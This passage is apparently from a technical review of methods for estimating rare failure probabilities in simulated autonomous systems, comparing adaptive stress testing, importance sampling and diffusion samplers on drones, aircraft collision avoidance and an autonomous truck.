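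Lipkis and Agogino repeated the estimate with 1,000 different random seeds and calculated a z-score for each, the error in ln μ divided by the estimated standard error. If the estimates were unbiased and the standard errors accurate, the z-scores would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation was 1.023, but the mean was 0.695, which is the upward bias described earlier. At a standard error of 0.575, that shift makes the estimated failure probability about 1.5 times the true value. If the z-scores are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 89% of the time, and nearly all the misses are overestimates, which are safer than underestimates.

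With 1,000 repetitions, the mean z-score has a standard error of 0.032, so the data would fit any limit between about 0.63 and 0.76, including ln 2. Until someone explains the shift, a tester who corrected for it would be relying on a constant measured on one problem. Lipkis and Agogino also leave open how the results depend on the scaling of the distance to failure.

### A hovering drone with a sign error

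The third problem is the hovering multirotor from the previous section. It has no formula for μ, but Lipkis and Agogino know the system's fault because they built it in. The square extends one unit from its centre in each direction, and the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 along each axis. At each step the controller applies a correction proportional to the larger displacement, with a gain of 0.25. It corrects only one axis at a time because correcting both could turn the drone.

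To prevent jitter, the controller is supposed to do nothing when the drone is very close to the centre. Because of a sign error, it does nothing in a different region:

$$|x|+|y| < 0.05 \ \text{ (intended)}, \qquad \big|\,|x|-|y|\,\big| < 0.05 \ \text{ (programmed)}.$$

The programmed region contains both diagonals of the square. A drone at (0.6, 0) receives a correction, but one at (0.6, 0.58) receives none, although it is much further from the centre. An engineer who tested by displacing the drone along one axis at a time would see the controller respond correctly.

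Random gusts rarely expose the fault because the corridors are narrow. Even if the drone is exactly on a diagonal, the next gust leaves it inside the corridor only about 28% of the time. Lipkis and Agogino saw no failures in 10 million plain runs, the same number their Markov chain used. By the rule of three, this puts the failure probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷. The AST policy, which could observe the drone's position but not the controller's code, found the corridors in about a thousandth as many runs.

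The evidence of a fault is where the failures occur, because strong enough gusts can push even a correctly controlled drone out of the square. The training figures imply about ten steps per run. Over ten steps, the most likely set of gusts that pushes the drone out through a corridor is a little over 4 standard deviations from calm, compared with about 6.6 for a push straight along one axis against the controller. A search for the most likely failure therefore leads to the corridors. Lipkis and Agogino do not report a search on the corrected controller, which would have shown directly how the failures change without the fault.

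### Solving the drone problem without sampling

The runway and drone tests show that an estimator can give a roughly correct answer for probabilities between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹¹. But structural engineers have a standard method that would solve the drone problem with no sampling at all. As *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains, the *first-order reliability method* transforms the inputs into independent standard normal numbers and finds the failing point nearest to the origin. It then treats the boundary of the failure region as flat at that point. If the point is at distance β, the estimate is

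$$\mu \approx \Phi(-\beta).$$

For standard normal inputs, the nearest failing point is also the most likely failure, so this method and AST search for the same point. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) describes such methods as turning the estimation of μ into a constrained optimisation problem, which is also how Lipkis and Agogino describe AST. In the drone problem, the most likely failure is five drops of three metres, at a distance of √45 = 6.708. The boundary is flat, so the exact failure probability is Φ(−6.708). The search has to be accurate, because stopping at a failure half a unit further out would make the estimate about 35 times too low.

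Importance sampling is less sensitive to such errors and would also do well here. If a tester centres each gust on a drop of three metres, the relative variance per run is 7.7, so 770 runs give a 10% error. Lipkis and Agogino describe their Markov chain method as a vast improvement on their earlier importance sampling, but they tested the two on different problems. On the drone problem, importance sampling centred on the exact mode would need far fewer runs than the 10 million that path sampling used. We cannot tell from this test whether the Markov chain method is better for complicated failure regions, though it may well be.

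Both problems also have few random inputs, five for the drone and eleven for the runway, and it is easy to guess how the failures happen. Neither test shows how the methods behave when a search misses a kind of failure, because the drone problem has only one kind and the runway problem's two are mirror images that a policy can find from random starts on either side.

### Known answers for harder questions

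There seems to be no published repetition of these three experiments by another group, but other researchers have tested related methods on problems with exact answers. The two-dimensional formula that Sinha and colleagues used is a better test for overlooked failures. Its inputs are two standard normal numbers, and it fails when the first is beyond 3 in either direction and the second is above 3. The failure region therefore consists of two separate corners, and

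$$\mu = 2\,[1-\Phi(3)]^2 \approx 3.6\times 10^{-6}.$$

A method that found the same single corner in every trial would have an error of at least 50%. Splitting and both versions of bridge sampling had errors between 7% and 23%, so they must usually have covered both corners. When Sinha and colleagues relaxed the threshold until failures were more common than about one in a thousand, plain sampling became the more efficient method.

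Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling*, tested a method that moves a cloud of points towards the failure region in partly random steps. It then fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the cloud and uses the mixture as a proposal. One of their test problems has two inputs and a single failure region with a curved boundary. In its rarer version, 100 million plain draws produced no failure, so they tested the method against the average of five of its own long runs, 7.1425 × 10⁻¹⁰. With only two inputs, we can also calculate the probability by ordinary numerical integration, which gives 7.146 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their reference is therefore correct to within 0.05%.

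Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to calculate μ from the cloud alone, using an identity that holds exactly in theory, but the estimate was unstable because a few points far from the failure region dominated the average.

An exact answer can also show whether a sampler reproduces the whole failure distribution. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) tests this on a random walk of 100 steps up or down. The rare event is an excursion, a walk that never goes below its starting level and ends back at it. Excursions occur with probability 0.0016, and there are about 2 × 10²⁷ of them, all equally likely. A program that had learned only one excursion would succeed in every run, but its runs would have zero entropy. An exact sampler has an entropy of 62.9. The paper therefore tracks both entropy and success rate as its programs learn. It trains them on a slightly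 softened version of the condition, which also has an exact solution.

Tests with many more inputs are common in structural engineering. *A direct importance sampling-based framework for rare event uncertainty quantification* (Eshra, 2024) includes problems with several hundred random variables. But a large number of inputs does not by itself make a test hard. If the drone flew for 300 seconds and failed when the sum of the gusts exceeded a fixed limit, the boundary would still be flat and the first-order method would still be exact.

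A problem with an equally simple formula can be much harder when the failure boundary is curved. Suppose a system has 300 standard normal disturbances and fails when the sum of their squares exceeds about 506. The chi-squared distribution gives a failure probability of 10⁻¹². The failures lie in every direction from the origin, and no single failure is most likely. The first-order method would find a failing point at distance 22.5 from the origin and estimate the probability at roughly 10⁻¹¹². A proposal centred on that point would miss nearly all the other failures.

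## Simulator experiments checked against brute-force sampling

Most simulated systems have no formula for the failure probability μ. If failures are not too rare, a tester can get a reference answer by brute force, running millions of plain simulations. The tester can then compare a faster method's estimate of μ with the share of plain runs that fail, and compare the failures the method finds with those in the plain runs. The reference estimate of μ also has a relative sampling error of about 10% with 100 failures and 3% with 1,000.

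### Crashes at a T-junction

In 2020, Corso and colleagues tested the exact step rule on a car turning left at a T-junction, using failure probabilities v(s) computed on a grid. Every 0.18 seconds, another driver had a 2.4% chance of doing something unexpected: 1% each for mild braking and mild acceleration, and 0.1% each for hard braking, hard acceleration, switching the turn signal and changing the plan to turn. Crashes were so common that about a thousand plain runs gave a rough reference for two cars. The standard errors for five cars imply about 10,000 runs.

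| Method | Crash rate, two cars | Crash rate, five cars | Log-likelihood of crashes, two cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.008 | 0.0011 | −0.31 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | 0.0027 | −0.45 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 0.050 | 0.033 | −5.29 |
| Dynamic programming rule | 0.167 | 0.222 | −0.66 |

The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per time step, since drawing the seven options with equal probability would give an average of −5.27. Making all disturbances equally likely raises the crash rate, but a ten-step crash found this way is typically more than 10²¹ times less likely than one from plain sampling.

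The dynamic programming rule raised the crash rate about 20-fold with two cars and 200-fold with five. With exact values of v, every run that could end in a crash would end in one. Errors in v may not explain all the two-car runs that ended without a crash, because the cars start from a range of positions and speeds. If the other car starts so far away that the test car always clears the junction first, no disturbance can cause a crash. If this were true of 80% of starts, the rule would be causing a crash in more than 80% of the runs where one was possible. Corso and colleagues do not report the share of starts from which a crash is impossible.

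The grid is another source of error. If its 15 speed values run evenly from zero to the drivers' desired speed of 29 metres per second, they are about 2 metres per second apart. Mild acceleration changes the speed by only 0.27 metres per second in one step, so the program has to interpolate. Near the edge of the failure region, it averages states that lead to a crash with states that do not, so the rule can steer a run into a state that looks dangerous on the grid but from which a crash is no longer possible. A rule that lost 16% of its remaining runs this way at each of ten steps would end with a crash rate of 17%.

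With five cars, the rule also depends on a neural network's approximate combination of the four pairwise solutions. If the five cars always start in the same places, none of the shortfall comes from the starting states, because plain sampling produces crashes from there. A tester could separate these causes by refining the grid, or by running the rule only from starts that led to a crash in plain sampling.

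The likelihoods also differ. Crashes from plain sampling, which are exact draws from the failure distribution, have an average log-likelihood of −0.31 per step, while crashes from the rule average −0.66. Over ten steps, this makes a typical crash from the rule about 30 times less likely. Starting states could also explain part of this gap. Unless the tester favours starts from which a crash is likely, the sample contains too many crashes from safer starts, which need rarer disturbances.

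### Failure probabilities from 50,000 runs

In 2024, Delecki and colleagues used a much larger reference, estimating μ for four systems from 10 million plain runs each. They then gave 50,000 runs per trial to SPAIS, which trains a proposal that depends on the current state, and to three other methods.

The inverted pendulum fails if random torques tip it more than 45 degrees from vertical within 20 steps. In the crosswalk problem, the disturbances are the pedestrian's accelerations and the car's errors in perceiving the pedestrian. In the collision avoidance problem, an intruder aircraft climbs or descends at random near an aircraft that has collision avoidance software. The F-16 has software that levels the wings and pulls up before the aircraft hits the ground. The disturbances are errors in the F-16's measured orientation and rotation.

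The table gives the average error over ten trials, with the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, in brackets.

| System | Numbers in x | μ | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% (81%) | −54% (53%) | −41% (47%) | −4% (6%) |
| Crosswalk | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | +15% (28%) | −22% (22%) | −26% (41%) | −2% (9%) |
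| Aircraft | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | +30% (54%) | −18% (26%) | −91% (91%) | −5% (18%) |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | +39% (74%) | +63% (113%) | −91% (94%) | +6% (9%) |

Plain sampling is unbiased, so its average errors come from chance. A trial of 50,000 runs contains only one to three failures on average.

SPAIS had the smallest errors on all four systems. Its average errors, between −5% and +6%, are too small to distinguish from zero because the reference values are uncertain. Ten million plain runs contain about 200 failures for the pendulum and 660 for the F-16, so the reference values have standard errors of 4% to 7%. For the pendulum, the typical error of a SPAIS estimate is smaller than the uncertainty of the reference value.

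To give estimates that vary as little from trial to trial as those of SPAIS, plain sampling would need about 14 million runs for the pendulum, 1.5 million for the F-16, 1 million for the crosswalk and 600,000 for the aircraft. SPAIS therefore cut the number of runs by a factor of 12 to 280, counting the runs it used for training.

SPAIS helped least on the aircraft problem, where the intruder's starting state is random. Like the runway algorithm, it changes the disturbances but draws the starting state from its original distribution, which may be why its estimates varied most on this problem. Delecki and colleagues conclude that SPAIS has at most half the variance of the other methods, but they measured the average size of the error, and on the aircraft problem the cross-entropy method's error was only 1.4 times that of SPAIS.

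The cross-entropy method found only one of the pendulum's two kinds of fall. Its estimates still varied no more between trials than those of SPAIS, so a tester without a reference value would have had no reason to prefer SPAIS.

Plots of the sampled runs help explain the other errors. For the aircraft, the cross-entropy proposal sampled more intruders below the aircraft under test than above it, while SPAIS sampled both equally. For the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the software would pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The cross-entropy proposal had a small average disturbance, so it could reach these failures only by being very wide, which leads to large weights and erratic estimates.

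The comparison may understate how well the policy-gradient method can perform. Its average error of 47% on the pendulum is close to what Corso and his co-authors had found with a single proposal on what appears to be the same problem. Their version with two proposals had an error of 10%, and SPAIS's 6% would be a modest improvement on that.

### Density, coverage and failure rate

DiFS, a diffusion model that generates whole input sequences, does not estimate μ, so Delecki and colleagues tested it by comparing generated failures with real ones. For each system, they took 1,000 real failures from plain sampling and 1,000 failures from each method, then compared the paths the system followed. They used two measures that Naeem, Oh and colleagues developed for image generators in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020).

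Both measures start by drawing a sphere B_i around each real failure, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real failures. With N real failures and M generated failures Y_j,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{Y_j \in B_i\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{some } Y_j \in B_i\}.$$

*Density* measures whether generated failures land where real ones are common. *Coverage* is the share of real failures with at least one generated failure nearby. The *failure rate* is the share of the sampler's draws that fail.

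Naeem and colleagues calculate that a perfect sampler would have an expected density of exactly 1 and an expected coverage slightly below 1. Coverage falls short because a sphere contains no generated points if the k points nearest its centre are all real. With equal numbers of real and generated points, each of these has a one-half chance of being real, so the expected coverage is about 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Delecki and colleagues used k = 5, which gives 0.969.

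The scores are less sensitive to proportions than one might expect from the name "density". Suppose a system has two equally common kinds of failure. A sampler that reproduces only one of them, but perfectly, has an expected density of 1 and a coverage of 0.50. If it produces both kinds, but one three times as often as the other, the density is still 1 and the coverage is 0.93. So coverage is useful for detecting a missing kind of failure, but it is much less sensitive to whether the kinds occur in the right proportions.

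Both measures can fail completely in high dimensions. Suppose the real failures are 1,000 sequences of 300 independent standard normal numbers, and a sampler returns only a sequence of zeros. This sequence is about 17 units from each real failure, while each real failure is about 22 units from its fifth-nearest other failure. The zero sequence is therefore inside all 1,000 spheres, and the sampler has perfect coverage. The tester should notice a problem from the sampler's density, which is 200.

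Comparing flight or vehicle paths instead of disturbances reduces this problem, because irrelevant noise has little effect on the path. The problem may also explain why, in the F-16 test by Kruse and colleagues, the mixture that produced only stalls scored higher on coverage of the sensor disturbances. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density also becomes unreliable for very large samples. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which outlying real samples inflate density, and proposes clipped versions of density and coverage.

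### More failures but less coverage

The DiFS tests covered five problems. The smallest is the two-dimensional formula with two separate failure corners, and the largest is an F-16 with 1,200 random inputs. The others are a pendulum, a car crossing an intersection and a lunar lander. The lander has noisy measurements of its horizontal position and orientation, and fails if it touches down outside the landing pad. Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with AST and with a cross-entropy method that fits a mixture of two normal distributions.

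DiFS had the highest density and coverage on every problem. On the F-16, its coverage was 0.981, compared with 0.002 for AST, which produced failures close to only 2 of the 1,000 real ones. DiFS's coverage is slightly above the 0.969 expected from a perfect sampler, so even higher coverage would not indicate a better sampler.

On the lunar lander, AST had the higher failure rate but much lower coverage:

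| Lunar lander | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| DiFS | 0.667 | 0.876 |

Failure rate alone doesn't measure how well a method samples the failure distribution, because a program that repeated a single failure would fail in every run, just as a perfect sampler would. AST is closer to such a program, because it searches for the single most likely failure. Its low coverage shows that its output is a poor sample of the failure distribution, but judging AST at its own task would require comparing the likelihood of the most likely failure that each method found.

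Safe runs are also a much smaller problem than missing failures, because a tester can discard safe runs but can't recover the kinds of failure that a sampler never produces by discarding more runs. At a failure rate of 0.667, a tester who discards the safe runs needs only 1.5 simulations per failure on average.

DiFS did not match the failure distribution perfectly either. Its coverage on the lander was 0.876, about what a sampler would score if it missed a tenth of the failures and reproduced the rest, or if it produced two equally common kinds of failure in a ratio of five to one. Even on the two-dimensional formula, DiFS had a coverage of only 0.839, although its density was 0.998. One possible cause is that a model conditioned on exactly the failure level tends to generate runs that only just fail.

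A method can also have a low failure rate but high coverage. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the DiFS approach to an intersection where both vehicles start at random positions and speeds. They trained a separate model for each road the other vehicle could come from. For the north road, only 0.48% of the generated runs ended in a crash, but the crashes had a coverage of 0.90. The cross-entropy method reached a crash rate of 1.3% there, but its coverage was 0.48.

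A good model can still have crash rates this low, because the other vehicle's behaviour is partly random even when the sensor noise is fixed, so the most dangerous noise does not always cause a crash. High coverage alone does not make a sampler useful. Plain sampling has the same coverage as a perfect sampler by definition, but it crashed in only 0.076% of runs on the north road. The diffusion model raised this rate about sixfold after 90 hours of training. On the south road, where plain sampling crashes about once in 690,000 runs, the diffusion model reached a crash rate of 21% and a coverage of 0.80 after 16 hours of training. The cross-entropy method found no crashes there.

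### What the reference runs cost

These comparisons depend on having enough real failures. The table shows how much plain sampling Delecki and colleagues did for the four simulators in the DiFS tests.

| System | Plain runs | μ | Expected failures | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,200 | 3.5 days |
| Intersection | 6 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,200 | 4.2 days |
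| F-16 | 10 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100 | 4.7 days |
| Lunar lander | 2 billion | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 | 520 days |

The reported failure probability for the two-dimensional formula is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, from 10 million runs. The exact value is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the printed exponent is probably a mistake.

DiFS trained on 100,000 runs of the lander. The same number of plain runs would have had about a 5% chance of producing a single failure, but verifying the result took 20,000 times as many runs as training the model. Wang and colleagues also needed a large reference sample. They ran the south road 707 million times to collect 1,028 crashes, and plain sampling for all four roads occupied a computer cluster for three weeks.

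Brute-force checks quickly become impractical as failures get rarer. At about 0.02 seconds per run of the lander simulation, collecting 1,000 failures when the failure probability μ is 10⁻⁹ would take about 700 years of processor time. Checking only μ, to within 10%, takes a tenth as many runs.

A thousand reference failures also provide little information about rare kinds of failure. If a particular kind makes up one in a thousand failures, there is a 37% chance that the reference contains no example of it. Even if the reference does contain one, a sampler that never produces that kind would lose almost no coverage. That kind could still be the most important to a regulator, for instance if it is the only one that causes deaths.

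Researchers can increase the noise to make failures common enough to check by brute-force sampling. Wang and colleagues chose their sensor noise partly to get a reasonable failure rate. A good result on the noisier system may not carry over to a quieter one, because the mix of failures changes. Suppose a system fails if one standard normal input exceeds 3 or another exceeds 4. The first kind of failure is about 43 times as common as the second. If the standard deviation of both inputs doubles, the first kind is only about 3 times as common. A method that finds both kinds easily in the noisy version could miss the second in the original.

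Another option is to choose events whose probability is easier to compute. Yang and colleagues do this for language models by asking whether a particular token (a word or part of a word) appears in the output. They can compute reference values for the whole vocabulary at once, which lets them check probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. They describe the search for realistic, rare and verifiable events as a research topic in itself.

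### Who ran the comparisons

The people who designed the T-junction rule, SPAIS and DiFS also tested them, and Kochenderfer co-wrote all three papers. Designers know how to get the best out of their own method and may put less effort into the alternatives, as the policy-gradient result on the pendulum suggests. The tests also can't show whether SPAIS or DiFS is the better sampler, because neither paper includes the other method. Both papers test an F-16, but it starts at 578 feet with the nose 27 degrees down in one and at 600 feet with the nose 30 degrees down in the other, so the failure probabilities differ too.

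No independent test from 2025 or 2026 seems to check SPAIS or DiFS against a brute-force reference. The intersection study by Wang and colleagues comes from the same Stanford group. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), most of whom also belong to that group, ran AST and DiFS on a commercial truck's software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They had no reference failures because none of their 2,000 plain runs ended in a crash.

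*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), from Arizona State University and Toyota, also uses a diffusion model to find failures. It trains the model on inputs together with the system's responses, then favours samples that a learned score rates as close to failure. It compares methods by their success in finding failures, which is the right test for falsification but does not show whether the failures occur in realistic proportions. Dietrich and colleagues checked their importance sampling estimate against 100 million plain runs, but the failure probability was 0.00845, more than a hundred times higher than any in the SPAIS tests.

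*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a replication from a neighbouring field, shows why independent tests matter. It repeated a study in which reinforcement learning combined with many-objective search had found more violations of driving requirements than random testing, but it did not confirm the advantage. It then redesigned the learning program to suit the states and actions of the driving problem, and the new version did outperform random testing.

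## Tests on collision avoidance software and a commercial truck

Developers have also tried these methods on industrial software, where nobody has collected enough failures by brute force to serve as a reference. Without that reference, a test can show which failures a search finds and how many runs it takes, but not how far an estimate of the failure probability μ is from the true value. ACAS X has the longest record of such tests.

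### Near collisions that ACAS X did not prevent

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from the radar-based airspace model and ran a separate tree search of 2,000 simulated flights from each. Eighteen searches found a near mid-air collision. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible from those starting positions or the search had missed one.

The researchers sorted the near collisions by hand. Timing caused several of them. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed the instruction. Simulated pilots take three seconds to follow a changed instruction, and the aircraft came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. In another case, one aircraft was turning at about 1.5 times the standard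 rate while the other descended fast, which left little time to react.

Some pilots flew against ACAS X's instruction before obeying it. ACAS X resolved most of these encounters and failed mainly when the pilot's opposing manoeuvre was very aggressive. In other cases, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee and colleagues think these cases are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator omits the traffic alerts that warn real pilots before the first instruction. ACAS X could intervene earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary instructions. Most of the near collisions had several causes.

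The team also tested encounters between three aircraft, which started at equal angles on a circle and flew towards its centre. With 1,000 simulated flights per search, 25 of 100 searches found a near collision. In some of these, all three aircraft received instructions to hold the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. This happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it, but here all three received conflicting messages.

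The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it. This is the closest the ACAS X tests come to checking the search against a known answer, because the search had no access to the code and still found a real design flaw that experts had identified independently.

### What plain sampling found in the same time

Lee and colleagues compared tree search with plain sampling in 2015. Their original reward gave every safe flight an infinite penalty, so the search could not rank safe flights and behaved largely like plain sampling. They replaced that penalty with one based on the miss distance. Both methods had the same computing time, up to about 40 minutes per encounter. Tree search found more near collisions as that time increased, while plain sampling found none.

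Finding zero near collisions is surprising because in the large evaluation of ACAS X described earlier, about 1.7 encounters in 10,000 ended in a near collision. Lee and colleagues do not say how many plain runs their time limit allowed, but at that rate, 1,000 runs for each of the 100 encounters would produce about 17 near collisions. One possible explanation is that most of the risk comes from a few unusual starting positions, which a sample of 100 may not include. Another is that the AST simulation had no sensor noise or altimeter errors, which safety evaluations of ACAS X include, so the search could not find near collisions that result from faulty measurements.

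Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each example, from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can mistake such numbers for evidence of exceptionally low risk, and they consider the densities meaningless even for comparing failures. That is too strong for encounters that have the same length and start, but the ACAS X examples differ in both length and start. The density also leaves out how unusual the starting positions are. In the example with the highest density, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, which Lee and colleagues describe as very rare in operation.

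### ACAS X against TCAS

Differential AST searches for failures of one system that another avoids, which made it a natural way to compare ACAS X with the software it was to replace. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, first presented the comparison. The fuller account by Lee and colleagues reports searching 2,700 encounters in each direction and keeping the ten best sequences from each.

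| Only this system fails | Near collisions among 27,000 sequences | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the search found 39% more near collisions for TCAS, but the number of encounters is a better measure because the ten best sequences from one search may differ only slightly. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. These numbers depend on how easily the search finds failures, so they do not measure how often either system fails.

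ACAS X tends to issue instructions later than TCAS. This avoids many unnecessary instructions but can be too late when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed before they could. It then strengthened the instructions in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no instruction, and the aircraft passed safely.

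TCAS failed differently, by reversing its instructions around the time the aircraft crossed in altitude. In one case the pilots' delayed responses made the aircraft cross three times before they came too close. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes rounded to 25 feet, and Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X handled this encounter better partly because its estimate is more accurate.

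Lee and colleagues belonged to the ACAS X validation team and reported their findings to the developers while the software was still being developed. RTCA, the US body that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. AST found examples of near collisions that could still happen with ACAS X. The overall risk was estimated by simulating large sets of encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

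### Small drones and flight planning

ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones, uses a tighter definition of failure, in which two aircraft come within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. The disturbances were the pilots' commands for turning, climbing and accelerating, and the simulated pilots obeyed the software after one second. A neural network trained with PPO performed significantly better than tree search.

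Lipkis and Agogino state in their conference slides that the learned policy caused a failure in 97% of runs. They do not report how likely the policy's pilot commands were, so this figure measures how well the policy forces failures, not how often they would occur. The one failure they illustrate is puzzling because its closest approach is listed as 183 feet horizontally, well outside the 50-foot limit.

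Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that GE was developing to turn a list of waypoints into a flight path. They counted a failure when the length the software gave for a curved segment differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the segment's radius and angle. The searcher placed 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and chose the wind at each.

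In 5,000 runs each, AST produced 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method produced 24, and plain sampling produced 5. Many failures came from two consecutive waypoints in the same place. In one example, the waypoints were about 500 feet apart, and the predicted path overshot the end of its curve by about three nautical miles.

It is less clear whether these failures matter in service. Moss and colleagues also ran 5,000 routes sampled from a database of real aircraft procedures and found no failures. The largest discrepancy on those routes was about two inches by their formula. An expert chose the distribution of waypoints used in the simulation, and it apparently produces combinations that the database does not contain.

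Moss and colleagues report that the AST failures were about 13 times as likely as the plain ones. Their printed formula divides one log-likelihood by another, but the other values in the results make sense only as ratios of likelihoods. A factor of 13 is a small gain for a method that looks for the most likely failure. Each flight plan contains 48 random numbers, so a typical plan has a log-density about 24 below the peak, and a factor of 13 raises it by only 2.6. The reward also favoured larger discrepancies, so the search was not purely for the most likely failure.

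### A runway detector with an estimated failure probability

One industrial test does estimate μ. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) studied a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, built the network. A flight simulator generated the images, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

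The input x has only two components, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance distribution gives more weight to positions close to the runway, where detection matters most.

With so few inputs, the team could fit a model that predicts which images fail. They used a Gaussian process, which also provides a measure of its own uncertainty. Each round added three images and refitted the model:

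1. One image came from where the model was most uncertain.
2. One came from the predicted boundary between failure and success.
3. One was a random draw from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x). This approximates a draw from the failure distribution.

The first two choices also favoured likely inputs in the early rounds, and this preference faded later. After 333 rounds, the network had missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. Plain sampling would have produced about six misses. The team then estimated the failure probability from the model's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points:

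$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat{g}(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where ĝ is 1 if the model predicts a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and it had settled after just over 400 images.

This estimate uses the model's predictions, whereas ordinary importance sampling uses real outcomes. The estimate therefore leaves out any failure region that the model misses, no matter how fine the grid is. It can also become steady because the model has stopped changing, even if the model is wrong. On three formulas with known answers, the same method had errors below 1%. The team chose one of these formulas because its failure region resembled the detector's.

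The team had no reference value for the detector, but at a failure probability of 0.0058, plain random sampling of about 17,000 images would have given one with a relative error of 10%. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distributions of angle and distance. It also leaves out variation in weather, time of day and airport. The company was using the method to supplement the FAA's certification process, alongside the usual procedures for aviation software.

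### A truck that avoided every crash in 2,000 plain runs

A driving simulation needs far more than two inputs, because the noise changes at every time step. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published tests of AST and DiFS on a planner from the autonomous trucking company Torc Robotics, where three of them work. They describe the tests as the first use of either method on a commercial driving system.

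In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, along and across the road. Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution for this error instead of measuring it. A run fails if the truck hits the other vehicle. The planner was a black box that exchanged messages with the search program through the simulator.

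A simple textbook model of a driver crashed in 40.1% of plain runs, so the scenario was not easy. The commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure probability in the scenario is about 0.15% under the assumed noise. The team then trained AST and DiFS for 1,000 runs each and evaluated them on 300 more.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Share with a collision | Mean log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
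|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 2.3 cents |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 52 cents |

The costs per collision exclude training. At the quoted price of $1.20 per hour, training and evaluation together cost about $17 for AST and $20 for DiFS, compared with $31 for the plain runs. Training was short because the simulation software limited the total running time, not because runs were expensive.

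The trained AST policy also worked outside its original scenario. When the team increased or decreased the cut-in distance by five metres, all 100 runs in each new scenario ended in a collision. AST's collisions were also more violent than those of DiFS, with a typical speed difference at impact of about 12.8 metres per second, compared with 10.7.

### Why AST's collisions were the less likely ones

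The log-probabilities seem to contradict the theory. AST's reward for a collision is the log-probability of its noise, so AST's collisions should be at least as likely as those from DiFS. Instead, their log-probabilities were lower by 1,380 on average, or a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability density. The mean is not an ideal measure of a search for a maximum, but Warner and colleagues also found that DiFS consistently produced the most likely individual collisions.

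In theory, the gap should be in the opposite direction. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS collisions as about as likely as plain runs, as we would expect of typical failures. The most likely failure (the mode) has no irrelevant noise, so with two noise values per time step, its log-density should be higher than a typical failure's by about one unit per step.

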